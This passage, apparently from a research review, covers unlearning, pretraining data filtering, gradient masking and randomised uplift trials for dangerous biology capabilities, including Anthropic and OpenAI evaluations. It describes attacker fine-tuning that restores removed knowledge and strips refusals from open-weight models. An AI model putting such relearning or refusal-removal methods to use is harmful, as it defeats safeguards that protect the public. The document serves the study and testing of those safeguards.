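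All three models then went through a relearning test of 500 steps. Lee and colleagues repeated the test at several training settings and kept the result most favourable to an attacker at each point in the test. The formerly knowledgeable model recovered Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the ideal model. The fresh network relearned at nearly the same speed as the ideal model. The formerly knowledgeable model and the fresh network had learned the same behaviour from the same teacher and differed only in their starting weights.

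### Why matching outputs is not matching knowledge

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model stores the answers to 1,000 questions as numbers k₁ to k₁₀₀₀ and multiplies each by a shared switch g before giving it:

answer to question i = g × kᵢ

With g = 1, the model answers everything correctly. It outputs zero every time if someone either sets g to 0 and leaves the stored numbers alone, or keeps g at 1 and sets all the stored numbers to 0. The two resulting models can't be told apart by their outputs.

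Suppose both models are then trained on the answer to question 1. In the model with its switch off, changing k₁ has no effect while g is 0, so training raises g, and the other 999 answers return too. In the model with empty storage, training mainly restores k₁, and the other 999 answers remain zero. Fine-tuning depends on how the outputs would change if the weights changed, which can't be learned by comparing outputs. Real networks are far more complicated, but the toy model fits what Yang and colleagues found, including the return of facts that were absent from the new training data.

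Comparing outputs is therefore not enough for an open-weight model. The reference has to include the retrained model's behaviour after further training. The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning already covers this behaviour.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Nobody has the ideal model in practice, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an imperfect teacher. They applied a standard unlearning method to the knowledgeable model and then trained a fresh network to copy the resulting model's outputs. The teacher's weights still held the knowledge, but its outputs revealed little of it for the student to learn.

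The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. One method, RMU, produced a worse arithmetic teacher, so its student was noticeably less resistant to relearning. That teacher could still do 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher. The developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, because copying the teacher into the student uses unlabelled text.

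The drawback is that training a fresh network costs about as much as training the original. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights only partly before the copying:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 reinitializes it completely. Values in between keep part of the original, so the model needs less training to recover its useful abilities. More damage gave more resistance but took more compute, and in the language experiment resistance and compute rose roughly in proportion. At its strongest setting, the method, called UNDO, matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute.

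That saving comes from experiments on small models, where the forbidden subject made up as much as half of the training data. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using the WMDP questions on biology and cyber attacks. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, because the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. For a developer who already distils large models into smaller ones to save money, unlearning first would add little cost.

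### Models that never learned the subject

The retrained model is the standard for resistance, and some researchers train one directly. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on the biology of dangerous pathogens and some without it. Their strongest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Another version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could restore harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

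When the filtered models had to rate each answer separately, they performed at chance on the hazardous biology questions. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas attackers can undo most earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text also did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly defeated a safeguard the team added after training.

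O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, and note that producing WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000. They also tried adding false documents about the subject to make it harder to relearn, but this gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores.

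Filters miss some hazardous passages, which may appear in otherwise harmless documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with selective gradient masking, which concentrates knowledge of a subject in one part of the network during training so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. They reserved a small share of the weights in each layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights could change. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

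What the model learned from unlabelled examples also tended to end up in the reserved weights, apparently because it was already using those weights for the subject. In an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, a 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. After the reserved weights were deleted, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. When data is filtered instead, the model learns fully from every document the filter misses. The leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

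The masking has to begin before the model learns the subject. When *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same rule to a model that had already finished pretraining, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the deletion. The rule keeps new knowledge out of the retained weights but does not remove knowledge already there.

### Ignorance measured in compute

Several of these studies report their results as an amount of compute. The raw measure, loss, is a model's average error in predicting text. It is hard to interpret because equal drops can take very different amounts of training: a fall from 10 to 9 takes very little, while a fall from 3 to 2 takes a great deal. Shilov and colleagues therefore estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on the forbidden subject as the model with that knowledge removed.

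They trained unfiltered models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, about 6 × parameters × tokens, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each subject. To rate a capped model, they measured its loss on biology text, found the C at which the curve gives the same loss, and compared that C with the compute of the full unfiltered run.

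The largest model on the curve had 254 million parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 5.1 billion tokens, so C is about 7.7 × 10^18 operations. The model with gradient masking had a compute penalty of 99% on biology, so an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 1% of that compute, or 7.7 × 10^16 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of a model's size, so the unfiltered model would be a tenth as large, with about 25 million parameters and 500 million training tokens. That is slightly smaller than any model used to fit the curve, so the 99% is an extrapolation.

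Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They ran relearning tests on the resulting models and on a model unlearned with RMU after training. A negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge |
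|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter gained one percentage point on biology and lost 60 on the related sciences. Masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they trained on it in the time freed by filtering.

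Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. During training, they either ignored the model's errors on those tokens or replaced the tokens with a blank marker so that the model never saw them. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering.

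The trained models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/30 of the compute, and the token-filtered model's loss with less than 1/7,000. The second figure needs some caution because it seems to be extrapolated beyond the measured sizes. By the square rule, it corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest one trained. On multiple-choice medical exams, both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on more distant subjects.

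A rule that names "a model trained without medical text" as its reference would be ambiguous, because the document-filtered and token-filtered models both fit that description but differ by a factor of more than 200 on this measure.

Regulators could also base a relative cap on the compute measure. A rule could require a new model to know no more about a subject than an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the new model's compute. This small reference model would take much less compute to train than a full retrained one. But 1% of the compute in a run a hundred times as large equals all the compute in the original run, so the rule would have to set a fixed amount of compute instead of a percentage. Shilov and colleagues warn that loss, a proxy for what a model can do, may not reflect performance on real tasks, and that frontier models might learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses.

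*DETER* (2026) similarly argues that a model can keep learning a subject from the retained text even after careful filtering. Its method uses the documents that the filter removed as examples of what the model should not learn, and suppresses the subject throughout pretraining. The resulting model could know less about the subject than the retrained model, which would satisfy a cap but not retrain equivalence.

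### Side effects and missing text

Filters can remove a lot of harmless material. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not lower scores on tests unrelated to biology, although they accept that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

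A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model did well because familiar words are easy to tell from unfamiliar ones. However, the filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily set different rules for each.

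A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, stopped models from using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Shilov and colleagues expect that models trained with gradient masking can also use information in the prompt, but they did not test this.

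Under a relative cap, this may be acceptable, since the retrained model could use the abstract too. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person with a search tool could find the text without the model. But an abstract is short and written to be understood. A strong model could also combine and explain scattered technical papers that a novice could find but not follow, and the test did not measure this. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for closed models, because a company could offer everyone the same model without the knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

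### Who can build the reference

Filtering takes little compute if the developer does it before training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. But a developer who has already trained an unfiltered model needs a second full training run to obtain the reference. For a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues', that run takes about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, and frontier models take far more.

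Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and concluded that a retrained model generally cannot be used as the direct reference for large language models, because the training data is so large and outside auditors have no access to it. Only the developer could build such a reference model for a frontier model.

Gradient masking might produce both models with little more compute than training one, since a single run gives a knowledgeable version before the deletion and an ignorant version after it. In Shilov and colleagues' main experiment, the knowledgeable version was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this to 30%, but the penalty after deletion then fell to 88%, compared with 95% for ordinary filtering. An auditor who used this ignorant version as the reference would therefore have a model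 that knew somewhat more biology than an ordinary filtered model.

UCD shows what a pair of small models can do. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, and used the difference between them to correct a larger model:

log P_new(y|x) = log P(y|x) − α × [log A_forget(y|x) − log A_retain(y|x)]

P is the large model, A_forget and A_retain are the small ones, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the small model trained on the forget set gives a word 50% probability and the other gives it 1%, then α = 1 divides the large model's probability for that word by 50 before rescaling. If the gap between the small models is always proportional to the gap between the large model and its retrained version, some value of α recovers the retrained model's outputs exactly. On the MUSE news articles, two 7-billion-parameter models brought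 a 13-billion-parameter model close to its retrained reference (see the table of scores above).

The correction works for facts that models of both sizes can memorise. If only the large model can learn something from the forget set, the small models will not differ on it, and the correction will miss it. Small models are also too weak for the tests that matter most. Shilov and colleagues could not get meaningful results on WMDP from their small models, and Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

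A series of small models can still show whether a method works better or worse as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective with size. An unfiltered model needed a smaller share of the full run's compute to match a filtered one as the models grew. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to relearn the subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model unlearned with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to relearn it as a model that had never seen the medical terms, and the gap was widening with size. These trends cannot show how much of a missing subject a frontier model would work out from the remaining text, because that depends on reasoning that the small models do not have.

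## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

The experiments so far compared models with each other and did not involve people using them to complete tasks. A cap on uplift concerns what people achieve with a model, and the most direct way to measure that is a randomised trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, but only one may use the model. The other, the control group, is the reference. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for example in their skill with computers. Graders should mark the results without knowing which group produced them, so that their expectations don't affect the marks, but participants always know whether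 they have a chatbot.

Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can point in opposite directions, as these invented figures show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 1% | 40% |
| Success with the model | 3% | 60% |
| Difference | 2 points | 20 points |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.5 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 people who try | 20 | 200 |

A rule against more than doubling the success rate would block model A and allow model B, while a rule against raising it by more than 10 points would block model B and allow model A.

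Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% success rate corresponds to odds of 1.5. For model A, the odds ratio is 3.06, almost the same as the ordinary ratio. For model B, it is 2.25, well above the ordinary ratio of 1.5. Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates will overestimate the uplift, especially on tasks that many people complete.

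Rare outcomes are hard to measure in any of these forms of trial. With 100 people in each group, a rise from 1% to 3% means three successes instead of one, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

### Early null results and Anthropic's 2025 trial

In early 2024, the AI company OpenAI and the US research organisation RAND each published a trial on tasks related to planning a biological attack. Both trials compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model, and found no statistically significant benefit from the model. Anthropic (2025), another AI company, argues in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* that its own later results update these findings, because models improved substantially between late 2023 and mid-2025.

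Anthropic describes its main trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a public report on the model's tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through outside firms, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Anthropic does not say whether the graders knew which group had written each plan.

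| Group | Average score | Difference from control | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 38 points | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable. It associated a ratio of at least 5, or a gain of at least 80 points, with significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out danger and released the model with stricter protections as a precaution.

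Even a perfect model could not have reached the upper thresholds, because the control group scored 25%. The LessWrong post *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that five times that score is 125%. The alternative threshold, 80 points above the control score, would be 105%. Both thresholds are reachable only if the control group scores 20% or less. A reply quoted in the post, apparently from somebody at Anthropic, concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and adds that the company measures uplift in several ways.

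The ratio also depends heavily on the results of a few people. If the control group's true average were 12%, the bottom of its margin, the ratio for Opus 4 would be about 5.3, above the upper threshold. If the average were 38%, the top of the margin, the ratio would be about 1.7, well within the acceptable range.

The scores measure the quality of a plan, not whether it would work. Participants with Claude scored much higher, but everyone in both groups made at least one critical error, so the trial doesn't show that Claude helped anyone produce a complete plan. Anthropic calls written trials substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It says it kept a similar threshold anyway to be conservative.

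### Novices in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic tried to find out whether better plans lead to better laboratory work by having eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures. It saw no sign of uplift, but the people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that study, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks as often as they liked. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The participants received safety training but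 no instruction in laboratory technique.

The control group could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and discussion forums, but could not post questions or contact anyone. Firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

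The researchers registered the main outcome publicly before the trial began, so they could not choose a more flattering one later. Participants worked under code names. Two couriers who took no part in the analysis collected the samples and mixed them across groups before anyone assessed them.

Five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the model cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

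Other results favoured the AI group. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. That comparison deserves less weight because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several the researchers made. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

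After seeing how few people finished, they also combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They concluded that models from mid-2025 gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase their completion of complex procedures.

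### Why a null result does not show that a cap is met

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so a null result was likely even if the model did double them.

A trial can show that a model satisfies a relative cap only if the top of its uncertainty interval for uplift is below the permitted amount, so failing to find uplift is not enough. In the Active Site trial, the top of the interval was about 7 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the counts. That trial could not have shown that the models met the 5-point tolerance used in the worked example at the start, even though the AI group did slightly worse.

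A larger trial could show that the uplift is below a chosen tolerance. If both groups truly succeed 6% of the time, the standard formula gives about 280 people per group for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the uplift is below 5 percentage points. For a tolerance of 1 point, the number rises to about 7,000 per group. Active Site needed eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory for 153 people, so probably no one can verify a strict tolerance on laboratory success this way.

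The trial also leaves out parts of the real problem. The researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, in part because newer models and specialised tools may help more.

### Novices at a computer

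*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models from about the same period and found a large effect. The study, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Some took up to 13 hours. Control participants could search the internet, but only through a search page without AI answers. The others could use several leading models and compare their responses.

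The main result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high, or a gain of about 12 percentage points. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts scored without AI. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

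The study was small, with 57 participants, and only the 47 who did the programming tasks were randomly assigned. The other ten, who had no science background, did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. A few participants also found some of the questions online. Still, the effect was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of problems.

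Since both studies used similar models and blocked AI search for the control group, much of the gap between their results probably comes from the tasks. A model can often answer a written question completely, but in the laboratory it can only advise someone who still has to do the work and notice when something goes wrong. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that demonstrations teach some practical skills better than text.

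A regulator who capped uplift as measured by written tests might therefore restrict a model that adds little in practice. A regulator who relied on laboratory trials could instead miss real uplift, if the trials happened to use the tasks where text helps least.

### What the control group may use

In all of these trials, the control group could use the internet. Keeping that group offline would have made the models look more helpful, because the internet already provides much of the same information. The table below adds two more control groups to the worked example from the start, in which 12% of novices complete the task with the new model.

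| The control group may use | Its success rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | 1% | 11 points | 12 |
| Search without AI | 2% | 10 points | 6 |
| Search with AI answers | 5% | 7 points | 2.4 |
| An older model | 10% | 2 points | 1.2 |

The same pattern appears in real data. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which was 2.5 times the internet group's score but only 1.5 times the score of the group with Sonnet 4.

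Even a single document can make a difference. On the one set of problems where AI did not help in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed most of the model's advantage, which would have been in finding it. (This part of the study also suffered from an incomplete set of instructions and some refusals by the models, so the explanation is uncertain.)

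Anthropic argues that the internet is the right comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. But an ordinary search now often returns an AI-written answer, so a control group with internet access also has access to AI unless researchers block it. Anthropic does not say in its description of the Opus 4 trial whether they did. The company aims to measure uplift against the tools of 2023, and a control group that read AI answers in its search results would have had better tools than those.

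Keeping a control group from using AI is laborious. Active Site supplied participants' laptops and phones, filtered the network and blocked messaging apps. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group later said they had occasionally used AI to help them study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results.

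Hidden AI use in the control group makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose 2% of participants succeed without AI and 12% succeed with it, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model. The control group's success rate rises to 4.5%, so the measured difference between the groups falls from 10 points to 7.5, and the ratio of their success rates falls from 6 to 2.7. The ratio shrinks proportionally more because its denominator more than doubles.

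Strict rules can also make a control group weaker than novices would be in practice. Active Site's participants could not ask a friend, email an expert or post a question, all of which a real novice might do. A model can partly replace such help, so banning that help may increase the measured uplift.

A pre-AI baseline requires a control group that works without AI, and a post-AI baseline requires one that uses the models already on the market. A trial with three groups can cover both.

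### An older model as the control

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in a system card in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had the internet and the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had the internet and Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

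Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. In an earlier trial with Opus 4.5, the average was 5.6. Mythos Preview's improvement is 2.3 failures over Opus 4.6 but 1.3 over Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be a worse model than Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the trial conditions differed, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. With about ten people per group, chance may also explain some of the difference.

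The best result in each group matters more for safety than the average. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. Nobody in any group produced a complete protocol. If the danger comes from the rare person who gets everything right, this trial found no uplift, but it was far too small to detect a rare success.

Anthropic counted a result as notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The control groups showed how much the model helped, but because this cap was absolute, they did not affect whether the result counted as notable.

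### How well people use the model

An uplift trial measures a person and a model together, so a participant who uses the model badly makes it look less dangerous. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often did better than the novices who had access to them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices did not always accept the models' correct answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

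Anthropic found a smaller gap with experts. When Mythos Preview wrote the virology protocol on its own, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it.

Active Site's participants varied greatly in how much they used AI. Some barely used it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would not have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and that learning to prompt effectively may take more than a four-hour course.

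The relevant user for a safety cap is somebody with a strong motive and months to practise, so trials of ordinary volunteers probably understate what that user could do. Researchers could instead recruit skilled AI users who know no biology, but a cap would then have to state how skilled the reference person is and how much training they get.

### When nobody works without AI

Few developers run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Even some of Anthropic's recent human studies have no control group.

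In another exercise with Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten biologists, all with access to the model, to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged how much the model had helped and concluded that the results did not go beyond those of earlier models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports further tests with people, but without a group that worked without AI. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). They had to compare the model's help with their own idea of what a web search would have produced. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

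The same card describes an exercise in which five teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. This suggests that the model closes much of the gap between generalists and specialists, but no generalists worked without the model, so the size of the original gap is unknown. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

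Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to help novices make known weapons, and applies the corresponding protections whether or not a trial confirms that it can.

The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, again used estimates instead of a control group. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card, in which graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below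 the company's next threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have crossed it.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the people who had it became less convinced that it did. Estimates of uplift from participants or graders could therefore be too high or too low, and the size of the error can be measured only by having a group attempt the task without the model.

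## Comparisons with models already released

Trials with people take weeks and rarely have enough participants to check a strict tolerance. In a simpler audit without human participants, the auditor gives the new model and the reference model the same dangerous-capability tests and checks whether their scores differ by more than the permitted amount. This measures the models' own capabilities rather than what a person would achieve with them, but it costs far less and can be repeated for every release.

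### Scoring both models on the same questions

Suppose a rule allows a new model to score at most 5 percentage points more than the reference model on a 400-question test. The reference answers 200 questions correctly (50%) and the new model answers 208 (52%). An auditor who knows only these totals gets a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 8.9 points for the true difference. The top of the interval is above 5, so the auditor cannot conclude that the new model complies.

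Now suppose the auditor also compares the models' results on each question. The two models had the same result on 372 questions. Of the other 28, the new model alone got 18 right and the reference alone got 10 right. The difference is still 2 points, but the interval shrinks to between −0.6 and 4.6, so the new model passes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reason. For scores A and B on the same questions,

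Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Two models usually do worse on the same questions, so their scores have positive covariance, and the difference between them varies less than the separate scores suggest. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the models question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) likens an unpaired comparison to comparing students who sat an exam in different years, when the one with the higher mark may have had an easier paper. A model's answer to the same question also varies between attempts, and averaging several attempts reduces that noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points when the scores are unpaired, 8 when they are paired, and 2 to 4 when they are paired and averaged.

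An auditor can still be overconfident if the calculation treats related questions, such as several about one passage, as independent. Miller found that standard errors can triple once the calculation accounts for these groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes the useful check of comparing two sets of answers from the same model to confirm that the procedure finds no difference.

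A government test shows both the value and the limits of pairing results by challenge. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' institutes for testing advanced AI, gave OpenAI's o1 model 40 cybersecurity challenges before its release. It solved 45%, while the two best reference models each solved 35%. Each score had a standard error of about 8 points, so the totals alone show little about which model is better. But o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, so its results differed from each of the two best on only four challenges, all in o1's favour. Even that is weak evidence, because if two models were equally able, four such differences would all favour the same one an eighth of the time.

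### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, with access to tools such as a web browser. They assumed the attacker has technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

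The open-weight references were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed reference was OpenAI's own o3, and the biology tests used a version of it without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards, so comparing a model with o3 also gave a rough idea of where it stood against an absolute threshold.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers worked around the other models' refusals and blocked websites that contained answers. They also tested a commercial research tool, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing would help an open-weight model. They did not adversarially train the other models.

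| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | 1 point higher |
| Finding errors in protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
| Long answers about biological threats | Within the noise of all three | Lower |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Significantly higher | Lower |
| Four outside tests, on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing | About equal |

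In cybersecurity, o3 was the only reference model, and no version of gpt-oss beat it. The extra training raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges by less than the margin of error.

The study also suggests that halving the training data on a subject lowers a model's performance on it much less than the near-complete removal in the filtering experiments described earlier. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way.

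Only gpt-oss received the extra training, so the comparison probably overstated its lead over the other open-weight models. For a cap, this error is on the cautious side, because any other model that matched gpt-oss without the extra training was at least as capable on that test.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the results informed the release. An internal advisory group applied an absolute test and concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after the adversarial training. OpenAI then applied a relative test, asking whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. It judged this unlikely because another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. That finding concerns gpt-oss without the adversarial training, which makes the comparison like for like because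 the other models had not had such training either.

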